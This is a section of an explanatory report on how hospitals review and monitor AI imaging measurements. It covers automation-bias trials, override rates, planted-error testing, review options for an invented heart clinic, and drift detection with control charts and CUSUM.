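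The evidence differs depending on what information the person has. Some readers see the image and the AI's measurement together, some measure the image themselves before seeing the AI's result, and some clinicians have only the AI's measurement.

### Seeing the image and the number together

*AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) describes a randomised trial of bone age reading led by David Eng of Stanford University. Ninety-three radiologists at six American centres read 739 hand X-rays unaided and 792 with an AI bone age that they could accept or change. Measured against the reference standard set by a panel of four experts, the average error fell from 5.95 months without the AI to 5.36 months with it. The share of readings more than two years off fell from 1.8% (about 13 X-rays) to 0.5% (about four). David Rubin, a radiologist at New York University, said the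 average gain was unlikely to matter clinically.

Large errors became rarer overall, but the trial's main results don't show what radiologists did when the AI itself was far off, because they combine those X-rays with all the others. In one published example from the control group, the AI put a boy's bone age at 126 months, the expert panel at 100.5 and the radiologist, who never saw the AI's figure, at 105. A radiologist could evidently read this X-ray correctly unaided, but it is unknown whether one who saw the AI's figure, which was two years too high, would have rejected it.

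At one of the six centres, radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it. They were better readers than the radiologists at the other centres, but they more often replaced an accurate AI reading with a worse one.

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed ejection fraction in 3,495 heart ultrasound studies. Each study came with an outline of the left ventricle, drawn by either software or a sonographer, that they could adjust. They changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 points in 16.8% of studies with a software outline and 27.2% of those with a sonographer's outline. Changes that crossed the 35% threshold for a defibrillator were rarer, at 1.3% and 3.1%, but most of these patients had ejection fractions well above 35%, so few were likely to cross it.

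A low rate of change could also mean that cardiologists left the numbers alone. He and colleagues therefore compared the final values with those that other cardiologists had reported when the patients were originally scanned. The average difference was 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group, so the AI group did slightly better on this measure too.

The same comparison shows anchoring, with cardiologists staying close to the number they were given. In the AI group, their final numbers differed from it by an average of 2.8 points, but from the earlier cardiologist's number by 6.3 points. Trust in machines can't be the main explanation, because the cardiologists mostly couldn't tell whether software or a sonographer had drawn the outline, and they also stayed close to the first number in the sonographer group (3.8 points). Some of the closeness may not be psychological,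 because a cardiologist who adjusts an existing outline keeps the same clip and heartbeat, while one who starts afresh may choose others.

Anchoring to an accurate measurement does no harm and makes results more consistent. The trial can't show what happens when the measurement is inaccurate, because it had no MRI reference and didn't separate the studies in which the software was badly wrong. It also excluded 274 studies whose images were too poor for a sonographer to measure. Among the remaining poor images, cardiologists changed the AI's values about as much as the sonographers' (by 4.2 and 4.3 points on average).

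A more recent bone age experiment, *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2025), set out to study automation bias directly. Six radiologists in Taiwan read 200 X-rays with and without AI. The AI improved 16.8% of the readings by a year or more and worsened 2.3% by as much. Junior radiologists disagreed with the AI less often, so the researchers concluded that they were more prone to automation bias. But agreeing with the AI was usually right in this test. Its average error was 0.26 years, and all six radiologists had larger average errors even with its help. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the AI had trained partly on the same kind of expert ratings that served as the reference standard.

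*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists catch wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggested ratings correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

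| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these radiologists had the image in front of them. The experiment used categories rather than measurements, and software in use doesn't typically have an error rate of 30%, so the percentages won't transfer directly to bone age or ejection fraction. But they show that an expert who opens the image can still miss the mistake. Radiologists may not expect this to happen to them. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists. Seven raised automation bias or dependence on AI, mostly as a risk for the future. One thought that AI would make them more alert, because they would want to catch its mistakes.

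### Measuring first

A hospital can hide the software's number until the reader has recorded their own. This keeps the number from anchoring the reader's first estimate, although it may still anchor the final one.

*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) tested this order during live scanning in Copenhagen. Twenty operators, from medical students to senior trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, each scanned the same five patients. They measured a lump in the thyroid and graded its appearance, then ran S-Detect, a Samsung program that measures the lump and labels it possibly benign or possibly malignant. They then graded its appearance again. The size and the grade together determine whether guidelines recommend a biopsy, and three experts had agreed on the right answer for each patient.

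The biopsy decisions did not improve after the operators saw the AI result, with 69.8% correct before and 69.2% after. The operators changed their decision on 11 of the 90 scans with usable answers. Four of these changes corrected an error and seven introduced one. Students made seven of the 11 changes.

S-Detect's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators scanning the same patients, because each operator chose the frame it analysed. It recognised the only cancer in 15% of attempts. The person checking the output had also supplied the image it was based on, as the nurse does in the invented heart clinic. An operator who doesn't recognise a poor view has little basis for questioning the number that comes from it.

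The trial included only five patients, so each accounted for a fifth of the result, and one unusual lump could have changed it considerably. 100 scans of five people provide much less evidence than scans of 100 people. The trial is a reason to doubt that adding AI necessarily helps inexperienced operators, but it can't give a reliable figure for thyroid patients in general.

Studies of diagnosis rather than measurement also show readers abandoning correct first answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among readers of X-rays and by 9.6 among students after they saw incorrect AI feedback. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) reports that fracture-detection software led doctors to correct a wrong first diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to replace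 a right one with a wrong one in 1.5%.

The losses in the X-ray study were far smaller than those in the mammogram experiment. Committing to an answer first may well protect people, but the tasks and errors differed too much for the comparison to show whether it does. Committing first also takes time. In He and colleagues' trial, sonographers took a median of two minutes to measure an ejection fraction, which is the work the software was meant to save.

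### Having only the number

A clinician without the image can still check the number against what else is known about the patient. If the invented heart clinic reports an ejection fraction of 60% for a man who is breathless, has swollen legs and had a reading of 30% last year, his doctor has good reason to ask for another scan. In stroke, a core of 0 mL conflicts with a plain CT report that describes extensive damage. A bone age of 13 years would be surprising in a small eight-year-old with no signs of puberty.

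Such conflicts are often ambiguous. Some people have heart failure with a normal ejection fraction, so the doctor might take the 60% as a diagnosis rather than a warning. The software's errors can also look like normal results, which attract little attention. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (2026) tested two ejection fraction programs and found that on noisy or unusual images they tended to give values between 50% and 70%, whatever the patient's true value. A doctor who receives a normal result may not order another test that could expose the mistake.

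Small errors are even harder to notice. The faulty outline described earlier changed an invented patient's ejection fraction from 35% to 41.5%. No one could tell from the patient's symptoms which value was correct.

Nobody appears to have measured how often clinicians catch a wrong imaging measurement without seeing the image. Case reports can't be used to calculate a rate because they describe only the errors that somebody noticed. Sometimes the error is noticed too late, as with the man whose catheter drained nothing after a bladder scanner had measured fluid in his abdomen instead of his bladder.

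*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to this kind of oversight. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read text descriptions of the findings in 15 invented breast cases, without images. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which the researchers deliberately made wrong in half of the readings. The residents chose the right next step 84.0% of the time when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong.

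Nearly all of the loss was among residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the AI gave too low a risk for a cancer, only 12 of their 25 readings were correct. The accuracy of senior residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

The senior residents could compare the estimate with a description of the findings, which a family doctor given only an ejection fraction doesn't have. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, so they were easier to doubt than most measurement errors would be. But a doctor treating a real patient can examine them and order another test. The experiment suggests that specialist knowledge helps even without the image, but its percentages can't be used as the missing rate.

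### What an override rate can't show

Hospitals can easily count how often reviewers change the software's number, but the count is hard to interpret. If a cardiologist in the invented clinic opens every clip and changes 20 of 1,000 ejection fractions, that 2% override rate could come from accurate software and an alert reviewer, or from poor software and a passive one.

| Invented clinic, 1,000 measurements | Wrong numbers | Wrong numbers corrected | Right numbers changed | Errors left |
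|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, alert reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Good software, less careful reviewer | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor software, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

In the real studies, too, override rates alone are hard to interpret. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the two senior radiologists each disagreed with the AI on 65 of the 200 X-rays, but one had an average error of 0.35 years and the other 0.53. The most accurate of the six radiologists was a junior who disagreed on only 18. Martin and colleagues note that 43% of BoneXpert users change its result in under 5% of cases. That could reflect good software, passive users or both.

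A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are vigilant, because they may be overriding correct results. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), Playford, Brescacin and colleagues gave five cardiologists software that the researchers had developed to detect a severely narrowed heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The software flagged all 100 severe cases, but the cardiologists' detection rate rose only from 79.4% to 83.8% with its help, a difference that chance could explain. The cardiologists had some reason to doubt it, because it also flagged 18 of 50 patients whose narrowing was moderate.

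*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested the tool on children with brittle bone disease. When a majority of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI, they were correct in 76 of 86 instances.

Override counts also miss cases where a reader's confidence changes but their answer doesn't. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports that when residents reading mammograms changed only their confidence after seeing the AI, the main reason they gave was that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. A log would record those cases as agreement and wouldn't show that the resident had looked again.

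### Planted errors and blind re-measurement

A hospital can find out whether reviewers are passive by giving them numbers it knows are wrong. The invented clinic might alter the ejection fractions for 40 clips in a larger archived set and count how many the cardiologist corrects. If the cardiologist catches 20, the true catch rate probably lies between about 35% and 65%, a range narrow enough to distinguish an attentive reviewer from one who approves almost everything. The clinic has to keep the altered numbers out of patients' records, and it shouldn't reveal which clips are tests, because reviewers may look harder at those.

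The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial program's own mistakes. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the program's help, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm from the program.

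The clinic can also test how much the displayed measurement influences the reviewer. It could show one group of cardiologists 33% for a set of archived clips and another group 41% for the same clips. If the groups' final values average 34% and 40%, 6 of the 8 points of artificial difference remain after review, and the cardiologists are mostly repeating what they were shown.

Few researchers have tested how well people catch wrong AI measurements. In Cheng-Hsin General Hospital's registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Bone Age Assessment*, eight radiologists will read bone age with either "True AI" or "Fake AI", but the registry entry lists no results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan.

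Planted errors test the reviewer but provide little information about how often the software is wrong in daily use. To estimate that, the hospital needs blind re-measurement, in which someone measures a random sample of scans without seeing the software's or the reviewer's values. If the blind values are usually close to the software's, a low override rate is reassuring. If the blind values often differ from the software's but the reviewer's don't, the reviewer is probably anchored to the software's values.

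The sample has to be large, because if 5% of the measurements were badly wrong, 200 scans would include only about 10 of them. One blind reader isn't enough. In He and colleagues' trial, the final ejection fraction differed from the earlier cardiologist's by more than 5 points in about half of the studies, so a single disagreement doesn't show which measurement is wrong. For disputed scans, the clinic would need the average of several blind readers' measurements, or an MRI.

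Where readers measure before seeing the AI result, the hospital can routinely collect some of this evidence. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting both the changes that corrected an error and those that introduced one. Edström and colleagues' count of seven against four came from such records. The hospital still needs a reference standard to know which changes were mistakes.

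## Choosing how much human review a measurement needs

A hospital has to decide which of the software's numbers a person will check, how thoroughly, and whether before or after treatment starts. More review isn't always safer, because a reader who sees the number first may accept it out of automation bias, and a stroke patient loses brain tissue while waiting for the review.

### From full reading to no review

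The most thorough option is a full reading before anyone releases the number. A qualified person goes through the whole examination, checks or repeats the measurement, and looks for other disease. If this takes a cardiologist in the invented heart clinic 10 minutes, 1,000 scans take about 167 hours. Releasing the number also has to wait until a cardiologist is free, which could take minutes or days. A full reading catches unusable views and stray outlines, but usually not a false entry in the image header. It will also miss errors of a few points, because cardiologists' own measurements differ by that much.

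A quicker option is for the cardiologist to look only at the frames that the software measured, with its outline drawn on them. At one minute each, 1,000 scans take about 17 hours. The cardiologist will notice an outline that has strayed into the chamber above the ventricle, but could easily miss the small error that turned 35% into 41.5% in the earlier example. The cardiologist will also miss disease that shows only in other clips.

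In review by exception, people look only at the cases that automatic checks flag. With the check described earlier, the clinic would spend about 23 hours fully reading 140 of its 1,000 scans, compared with 17 hours to glance at every outline. It would still release five badly wrong numbers that nobody had looked at.

Breast screening in Europe can now use a form of review by exception. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026), at least one radiologist still reads every other mammogram. Vara also runs a monitoring system that returns a site to full reading when the equipment or the daily results move outside set limits. The software sorts mammograms and doesn't measure anything,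 but a hospital could review measurements in the same way. It would need to keep enough readers to resume full review at short notice, rather than cutting staff to match the smaller workload.

The Next Web points out that radiologists still read the mammograms in PRAIM, the main study behind the certification, so the study did not test this arrangement. Radiologists in Germany who used AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

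The clinic could instead review only the values near its treatment threshold. If 200 of the 1,000 measurements fall in the range worked out earlier, 23% to 47%, full readings of those would take about 33 hours. A narrower range of 29% to 41% would mean less work, but among 100 patients with a true value of 38%, about seven would measure below 29% and be referred for a defibrillator without review. Both ranges would miss large errors that land far from the threshold, such as a measurement of 60% for a failing heart.

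Another option is to release every number immediately and read a sample of the images later. A sample of 50 of the 1,000 scans takes about 8 hours to read and would include, on average, two or three of the 50 with badly wrong numbers. This does little for individual patients, but a large enough sample can expose a recurring fault. The clinic could also read every image within a few days of releasing its number. That takes as much work as reading them all beforehand, but the number is available immediately, and if treatment is weeks away, the reading still comes in time.

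With no review at all, the only remaining protection is the automatic checks and whatever the treating clinician knows about the patient.

| Option (invented clinic) | Reading time per 1,000 scans | Delay before release | Mainly catches | Mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading first | 167 hours | Until a reader is free | Visible errors; other disease | False header data; small errors |
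| Look at the outline | 17 hours | Shorter, but still needs a reader | Stray outlines | Small outline errors; disease in other clips |
| Review by exception | 23 hours | None for 860 scans | Errors that the checks can detect | Errors that pass the checks; disease in released scans |
| Review near the threshold | 33 hours | None for 800 scans | Small errors that would change treatment | Gross errors far from the threshold |
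| Later reading of a 5% sample | 8 hours | None | Recurring faults | Most individual errors |
| None | 0 | None | Nothing | Any error that the checks and the clinician miss |

### What decides between them

The most important consideration is how much harm a wrong treatment would do and whether doctors could undo it. Alteplase can cause a fatal brain haemorrhage, and reviewing the scan the next morning would be too late to prevent it. A defibrillator referral leads to more appointments and usually another heart scan before anyone operates, so doctors have several chances to catch a mistake. A missed referral doesn't lead to these checks, and a clinic that reviews only low measurements won't catch it.

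Thodberg and colleagues argue that an error in measuring bone age may do less harm than a missed cancer, though they allow for exceptions. Doctors usually follow growth over months or years, so a later X-ray can often show that an earlier one was misleading.

When a decision is both urgent and irreversible, a hospital can often split it into steps, taking the first on the software's number and having a person check the image before the second. The stroke patient in Kitchener could have set off for Hamilton based on two volumes alone, because calling back an ambulance does little harm. Removing a clot can't be undone, but the team had more than two hours to look at the images before that step.

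A value far from the threshold needs a different check from one close to it. If the clinic's software reports 60% when the true value is 35%, only a gross failure could explain so large an error, and a glance at the outline may expose it. If the software reports 37%, the decision may be wrong even if the outline looks perfect, so a glance adds little and the patient needs a better measurement, such as cardiac MRI.

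Review is also wasted if the reviewer can't see the error. Reviewers can't see when a cancer risk score is wrong, so the hospital would do better to spend the time following up patients. A reviewer can catch an infarct core wrongly measured as zero, but only if the hospital's review rule tells them to open the plain CT as well as the perfusion maps.

Software that rejects bad images reduces the need for people to look for them. Thodberg and colleagues report that BoneXpert rejects about 3% of X-rays in their own practice, mostly because of abnormal bones or a badly placed hand. At a hospital with 300 X-rays a year, a person would have to rate about nine. Maratova and colleagues had only eight rejections in their study of 1,285 X-rays, but they had excluded children with abnormal bone structure. Thodberg and colleagues write that neither of the two rival bone age programs they know of checks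 images as thoroughly. A buyer should test that claim, since it comes partly from a competitor.

### The search for other disease

When a doctor orders a scan to get one measurement, the radiologist who opens the image usually also checks everything else it shows. If software does the measuring and nobody opens the image, this check no longer happens. More accurate software doesn't solve the problem, because the measurement can be exactly right in a patient with an undiagnosed disease.

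Doctors order a bone age X-ray for a child who is unusually short, and the image may also show signs of the cause, such as Turner syndrome (a chromosome disorder that affects girls) or skeletal dysplasia (a group of disorders of bone growth). In the invented heart clinic, a clip could show a clot in the ventricle or fluid around the heart even if the ejection fraction was accurate.

The 18 radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed raised the same problem. For example, a program built for the prostate would ignore a rectal cancer visible on a prostate MRI. Many said unsupervised AI would have to detect every possible finding, including those in unexpected places.

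Suppose that five in every 1,000 scans at the hypothetical clinic show something important that nobody suspected, and that a cardiologist would notice four of them. If no cardiologist looked at the images, those four patients would go undiagnosed, almost as many as the five whose badly wrong measurements the automatic checks miss. A real clinic can estimate its own figure by reviewing a year of past reports and counting how often doctors acted on a finding unrelated to the reason for the scan.

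The loss is smaller if someone has recently searched a similar image of the same patient, or if a specialist will read another scan of the same area. There is no loss when, for example, a midwife uses the software on a woman who would otherwise have had no ultrasound, because no one would have had images of her to search.

Human readers also miss things. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes a company study of 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Its models searched each examination for many diseases at once, and specialists who didn't know the source of each finding judged a sample. The models increased the detection of 50 conditions by an average of about 40%, including 50.4% for pancreatic masses on CT. Unlike a program that only measures a bone or a ventricle, software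 of this kind may eventually do much of the searching for disease. It is still investigational, though, and radiologists review and sign its draft reports.

Checking the X-ray for disease doesn't have to delay the bone age measurement. Thodberg and colleagues divide the work of reading a hand X-ray into rating the bone age, which is slow and mechanical, and looking for disease, which is comparatively quick for a radiologist. A hospital could send the bone age to the child's doctor immediately and have a radiologist look for disease later that week.

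### How European hospitals use BoneXpert

The best evidence on how hospitals use such software is the survey by Thodberg and colleagues. They emailed eight multiple-choice questions to 282 radiologists in 149 European departments that used BoneXpert, first in June 2020 and again in October 2021. Ninety-seven radiologists from 80 departments in 18 countries answered.

A third of these radiologists (32) let BoneXpert take over the bone age rating completely, but only 17 said that they no longer looked at the image. At least 15 of the 32 therefore still opened the X-ray. Respondents could give more than one reason for not handing over completely. The most common, at 60%, was the need to look for signs of disease. Only 14% wanted to check the bone age, and 13% believed that the law required a radiologist to see every image.

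Most of these radiologists looked at the X-ray, but usually for a reason other than checking the bone age. So a hospital that records every X-ray as "seen by a radiologist" may still release bone ages that nobody has checked. Thodberg and colleagues therefore want makers to prove that a program is accurate on its own, including on poor images, even if they sell it only as an assistant to the radiologist.

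Departments with 300 or fewer X-rays a year were more likely to hand over the rating to BoneXpert than larger ones (41% against 25%). Thodberg and colleagues suggest this is because large specialist hospitals see more children with bone disease. More worryingly, only two of the 32 radiologists who had handed over the rating (6%) named their department's own validation as a reason to trust the software, compared with 13 of the other 65 (20%).

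These percentages don't describe European practice reliably. Two-thirds of the 282 radiologists didn't answer, so the share who no longer looked could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 72%. All 282 worked at hospitals that had already bought BoneXpert, and 99% of those who answered would recommend it. The answers are also at least five years old.

Visiana's staff ran the survey, and the company had little to gain from finding that most customers still opened the X-ray. The authors encourage that practice and advise endocrinologists and other doctors not to bypass the radiologist, since doctors who do could miss an important diagnosis. This advice is more convincing because it runs against the company's interest.

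### The case for leaving a measurement unreviewed

Human review adds variation. Maratova and colleagues cite evidence that two expert raters can differ by up to a year on a child's bone age. If a different radiologist adjusts the software's number at each visit, an apparent spurt in the child's maturity may only reflect the change of radiologist. In the BoneXpert survey, 97% of respondents valued the removal of this variation. Thodberg and colleagues recall that James Tanner, who helped develop one of the standard rating methods, was already looking forward in 1989 to "eliminating the all-too-fallible rater entirely".

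Software is also faster. The share of respondents who spent more than two minutes on each bone age fell from 86% before they used BoneXpert to 21% afterwards. The child's doctor may also get an automated result sooner, because radiologists often find the task tedious and pass it to junior colleagues, which can delay the report.

Staff shortages strengthen the argument for less human review. European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, although Vara estimates that about 97% are normal, according to The Next Web. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes the head of New York's public hospital system, the largest in the US, as saying it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed. He had in mind both the savings and AI's accuracy on breast cancer. The argument is strongest where no reader is available, because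 patients there may get no measurement unless an unreviewed one is accepted.

### The case against

In 2020 the chairs of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to wait before creating a route to market for autonomous imaging AI (*Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*, Diagnostic Imaging, July 2020). According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that scanners and imaging protocols vary widely between hospitals, and that published studies suggested programs often performed poorly when scanners, protocols and patients varied. They also said there was no reliable way to confirm that a program stayed accurate over time. Physicians also use the patient's history and notice secondary findings, which the chairs thought AI could not yet match.

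They objected to programs that declare an examination normal or rule out critical disease, but not to every unreviewed measurement. They welcomed software that would measure emphysema, fatty liver or bone loss in patients scanned for something else and send the results to the patient's care team. Radiologists often notice these diseases, but the findings get buried in the report. A radiologist would still read each scan and look for other disease.

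The ACR's current advice is stricter about unreviewed measurements. ACR (2026) announced that its Council had approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. The text the ACR put to the Council covers software that measures organs and lesions. It recommends that the software be used only by physicians who could do the same work without it and can judge whether its output is right. It also advises against passing on or permanently storing an AI result that such a physician hasn't included in the normal report. A family doctor who receives only an ejection fraction would not qualify as such a physician. The parameter is guidance, though, and physicians may depart from it with good reason.

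The ACR took a similar position on detection and triage software in a February 2026 letter to the FDA (ACR, 2026). It also warned that American practices receive no dedicated payment for testing and monitoring AI, so small ones will have to rely on the maker's assurances. This is a particular concern if small departments are also the most likely to leave the measurement to the software, as in the BoneXpert survey. The ACR plans to inspect how facilities govern and monitor their AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

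The RSNA has become more open to AI working without human review. In January 2024 it joined the ACR and three other radiology societies in a statement that includes ways to assess whether a tool is suitable "for possible autonomous function", in the words of AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. A later RSNA press release describes a proposal for AI to clear normal results and pass the rest to a radiologist. Many radiologists remain unconvinced. In an informal poll at the RSNA's 2025 meeting, 68.4% of respondents agreed that AI was not good enough to read chest X-rays alone (RSNA, 2025).

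Radiologists elsewhere have also asked for supervision. AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that the Australian and New Zealand college wants its members to supervise AI closely. News Ghana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports* says that Ghana's association told diagnostic centres to stop issuing AI reports that no licensed doctor has authorised. Both these societies and the companies on the other side have an interest in the outcome, since the software would replace the work of the societies' members and the companies have products to sell.

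In interviews by Chupetlovska and colleagues, 15 of 18 radiologists wanted humans to keep oversight of AI. Several warned against sending results straight to clinicians or patients because this could cause needless anxiety and follow-up tests. But seven wanted AI to take over measurements such as organ volumes, and all 18 said saving time would affect whether they used it. Two would reject even a very accurate program if it took eight or ten minutes per scan. The researchers conclude that AI is most attractive when workloads are heavy, which is also when careful oversight is hardest to sustain. The interviewees had all used AI and came from only two hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich, so their views may not be typical.

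The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. The supporters' evidence is strongest for the measurement itself, where a good program can be more consistent than a person. The objectors' best argument is about the rest of the image. Some BoneXpert respondents addressed both by letting the software do the rating while they kept looking for disease. The objection about differences between scanners and patients still applies to the measurement, and a hospital can answer it only by testing the software locally.

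### A protocol for the invented heart clinic

At the invented clinic, a cardiologist will look briefly at every scan and fully read those that fail a check or fall near the threshold. The clinic chose this level of review because defibrillator referrals can wait a few days, a falsely reassuring number is dangerous, and the clips may show other disease. If failed checks and near-threshold results overlap only by chance, about 312 of every 1,000 scans need a full reading and the other 688 need a one-minute look. This takes about 64 hours, compared with 167 for reading every scan fully.

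The protocol below is also invented, and its limits assume that the maker has corrected the software's bias of −2 points. The ACR parameter recommends that practices decide in advance who can take software offline, and the protocol's last three rules specify who can.

1. The report shows the ejection fraction with its likely range, such as "38% (26% to 50%)". Beside it are the clip with the software's outline, the previous value and its date, the result of each automatic check, and the software version.
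2. The report also states either "image not yet reviewed" or the name of the person who reviewed it and the time.
3. The nurse, the cardiologists and the doctor who requested the scan can all open the clips. Only a cardiologist can mark them as reviewed. The report gives a phone number for doctors who can't interpret the clips themselves.
4. A cardiologist looks at the outline and the other clips within two working days. The requesting doctor receives the number after that.
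5. The clinic releases a number immediately, marked "image not yet reviewed", only if all of these are true: a full heart ultrasound in the past year was normal, the new value is at least 50% and within 14 points of the last one, every check passed, and the patient has no new symptoms. A cardiologist still looks at the clips within a week.
6. A cardiologist fully reads the scan if the software refuses to give a number, any check fails, the value is 47% or lower, or it has changed by more than 14 points. The same applies if anyone sees something unexpected in the clips or thinks that the number doesn't fit the patient.
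7. Nobody refers a patient for a defibrillator on a handheld measurement alone. The patient first has a full ultrasound or cardiac MRI.
8. A patient who faints, has chest pain or is breathless at rest sees a doctor the same day, whatever the number.
9. The cardiologist on duty is responsible for all scans awaiting review. If one has waited more than two working days, the clinic manager finds another cardiologist to read it.
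10. Any nurse or cardiologist can reject the software's number for a patient. The cardiologist on duty can switch the software off for the whole clinic without asking the manager or the maker.
11. The cardiologist on duty must switch it off if the version changes without notice, the automatic checks stop working, or the clinic finds two badly wrong released numbers within a month.
12. While the software is off, sonographers measure ejection fraction by hand, and the most urgent patients go first. Only the lead cardiologist can switch the software back on, after the clinic has found the cause and retested the software on stored clips with known values.

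## Monitoring the software in use

Most radiology departments find software errors through routine work. A radiologist reports the scan, the department compares the report with the software's output, and staff investigate disagreements. When nobody reads the images, routine work produces nothing to compare the software's measurements with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises this problem for British hospitals that might let software report normal chest X-rays, and proposes that radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays. A hospital that relies on unreviewed measurements also has to create its own reference values.

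It has to keep creating them because of *drift*, a change in performance over time as patients, scanners or software change. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, the joint statement of five radiology societies, that AI needs more monitoring when it works autonomously. A quick look at each image isn't enough. The cardiologist in the invented heart clinic sees the software's outline and number together, so agreeing with them doesn't provide an independent value.

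### A baseline before launch

The invented clinic first runs the software in shadow mode for ten weeks, recording the measurements but hiding them from the treating doctors. At 100 patients a week, this gives 1,000 measurements, with an average of 57% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

The ten weeks are worthwhile because every later chart depends on this average. With 1,000 patients, its standard error is 12/√1000, or about 0.4 points. With 100 patients, it would be 1.2 points, more than half the size of a 2-point bias that the clinic would want to detect.

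The American College of Radiology (2025) describes hospitals that spend three to six months on a similar process. They test the software on cases with known answers, then on a limited number of current patients, before releasing it to everyone. The invented clinic also keeps the 100 clips from its validation study as a permanent test set. Each clip has a cardiac MRI value from the same day.

### Missing and rejected results

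Counts are the easiest thing to monitor. The clinic compares the number of scans its nurses made with the number of results that arrived, because a scan sent to the wrong server produces no result, and checking the results for errors would not reveal that one is missing.

A missing result can do harm if staff expect one. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, gives the example of a child with bleeding in the brain who waited hours for a report because the hospital's triage software didn't cover children. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but assumed the software would flag it.

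The clinic also counts how many scans its automatic checks flag. In the earlier example they flagged 14%, or about 14 scans a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly count will vary by chance but almost always stay between 4 and 24. A count of 30 might mean that a probe is failing or a new nurse needs more training. A count of zero almost certainly means that the checks have stopped working.

### Charts of the numbers

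Every week the clinic plots the average of its 100 ejection fractions on a control chart, a graph with limits that show how far chance alone is likely to move the average. Manufacturers use these charts to distinguish ordinary variation from a change with a specific cause. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to use them for medical AI.

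The standard error of a weekly average is 12/√100, or 1.2 points. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the 57% baseline, so an alarm occurs when the average is below 53.4% or above 60.6%. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 weeks, or seven years.

The chart is slow to detect small changes. If an update makes the software read 2 points too high, the average exceeds the upper limit in only about 9% of weeks. The clinic would wait about 11 weeks on average for an alarm, and 1,100 patients would have had a biased measurement by then.

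A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects the bias sooner because it adds up small deviations instead of judging each week separately. For high averages, the clinic calculates

new sum = old sum + (this week's average − 57) − 1

and sets the sum to zero whenever it would be negative. The 1 is half the bias that the clinic wants to detect. It pulls the sum back towards zero in ordinary weeks, while a 2-point bias adds about 1 point a week. An alarm sounds when the sum passes 3.6. A second sum does the same for low averages.

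Suppose the averages in four weeks are 59.0%, 58.5%, 59.4% and 59.0%. All four are within the control chart's limits, but the sum rises from 1.0 to 1.5, 2.9 and then 3.9, which sets off the alarm in the fourth week.

| Change in the invented clinic's weekly average | Control chart: average weeks to an alarm | CUSUM: average weeks to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | About 370 |
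| 1 point | 66 | 17 |
| 2 points | 11 | 4 |
| 5 points | 1.1 | 1.4 |

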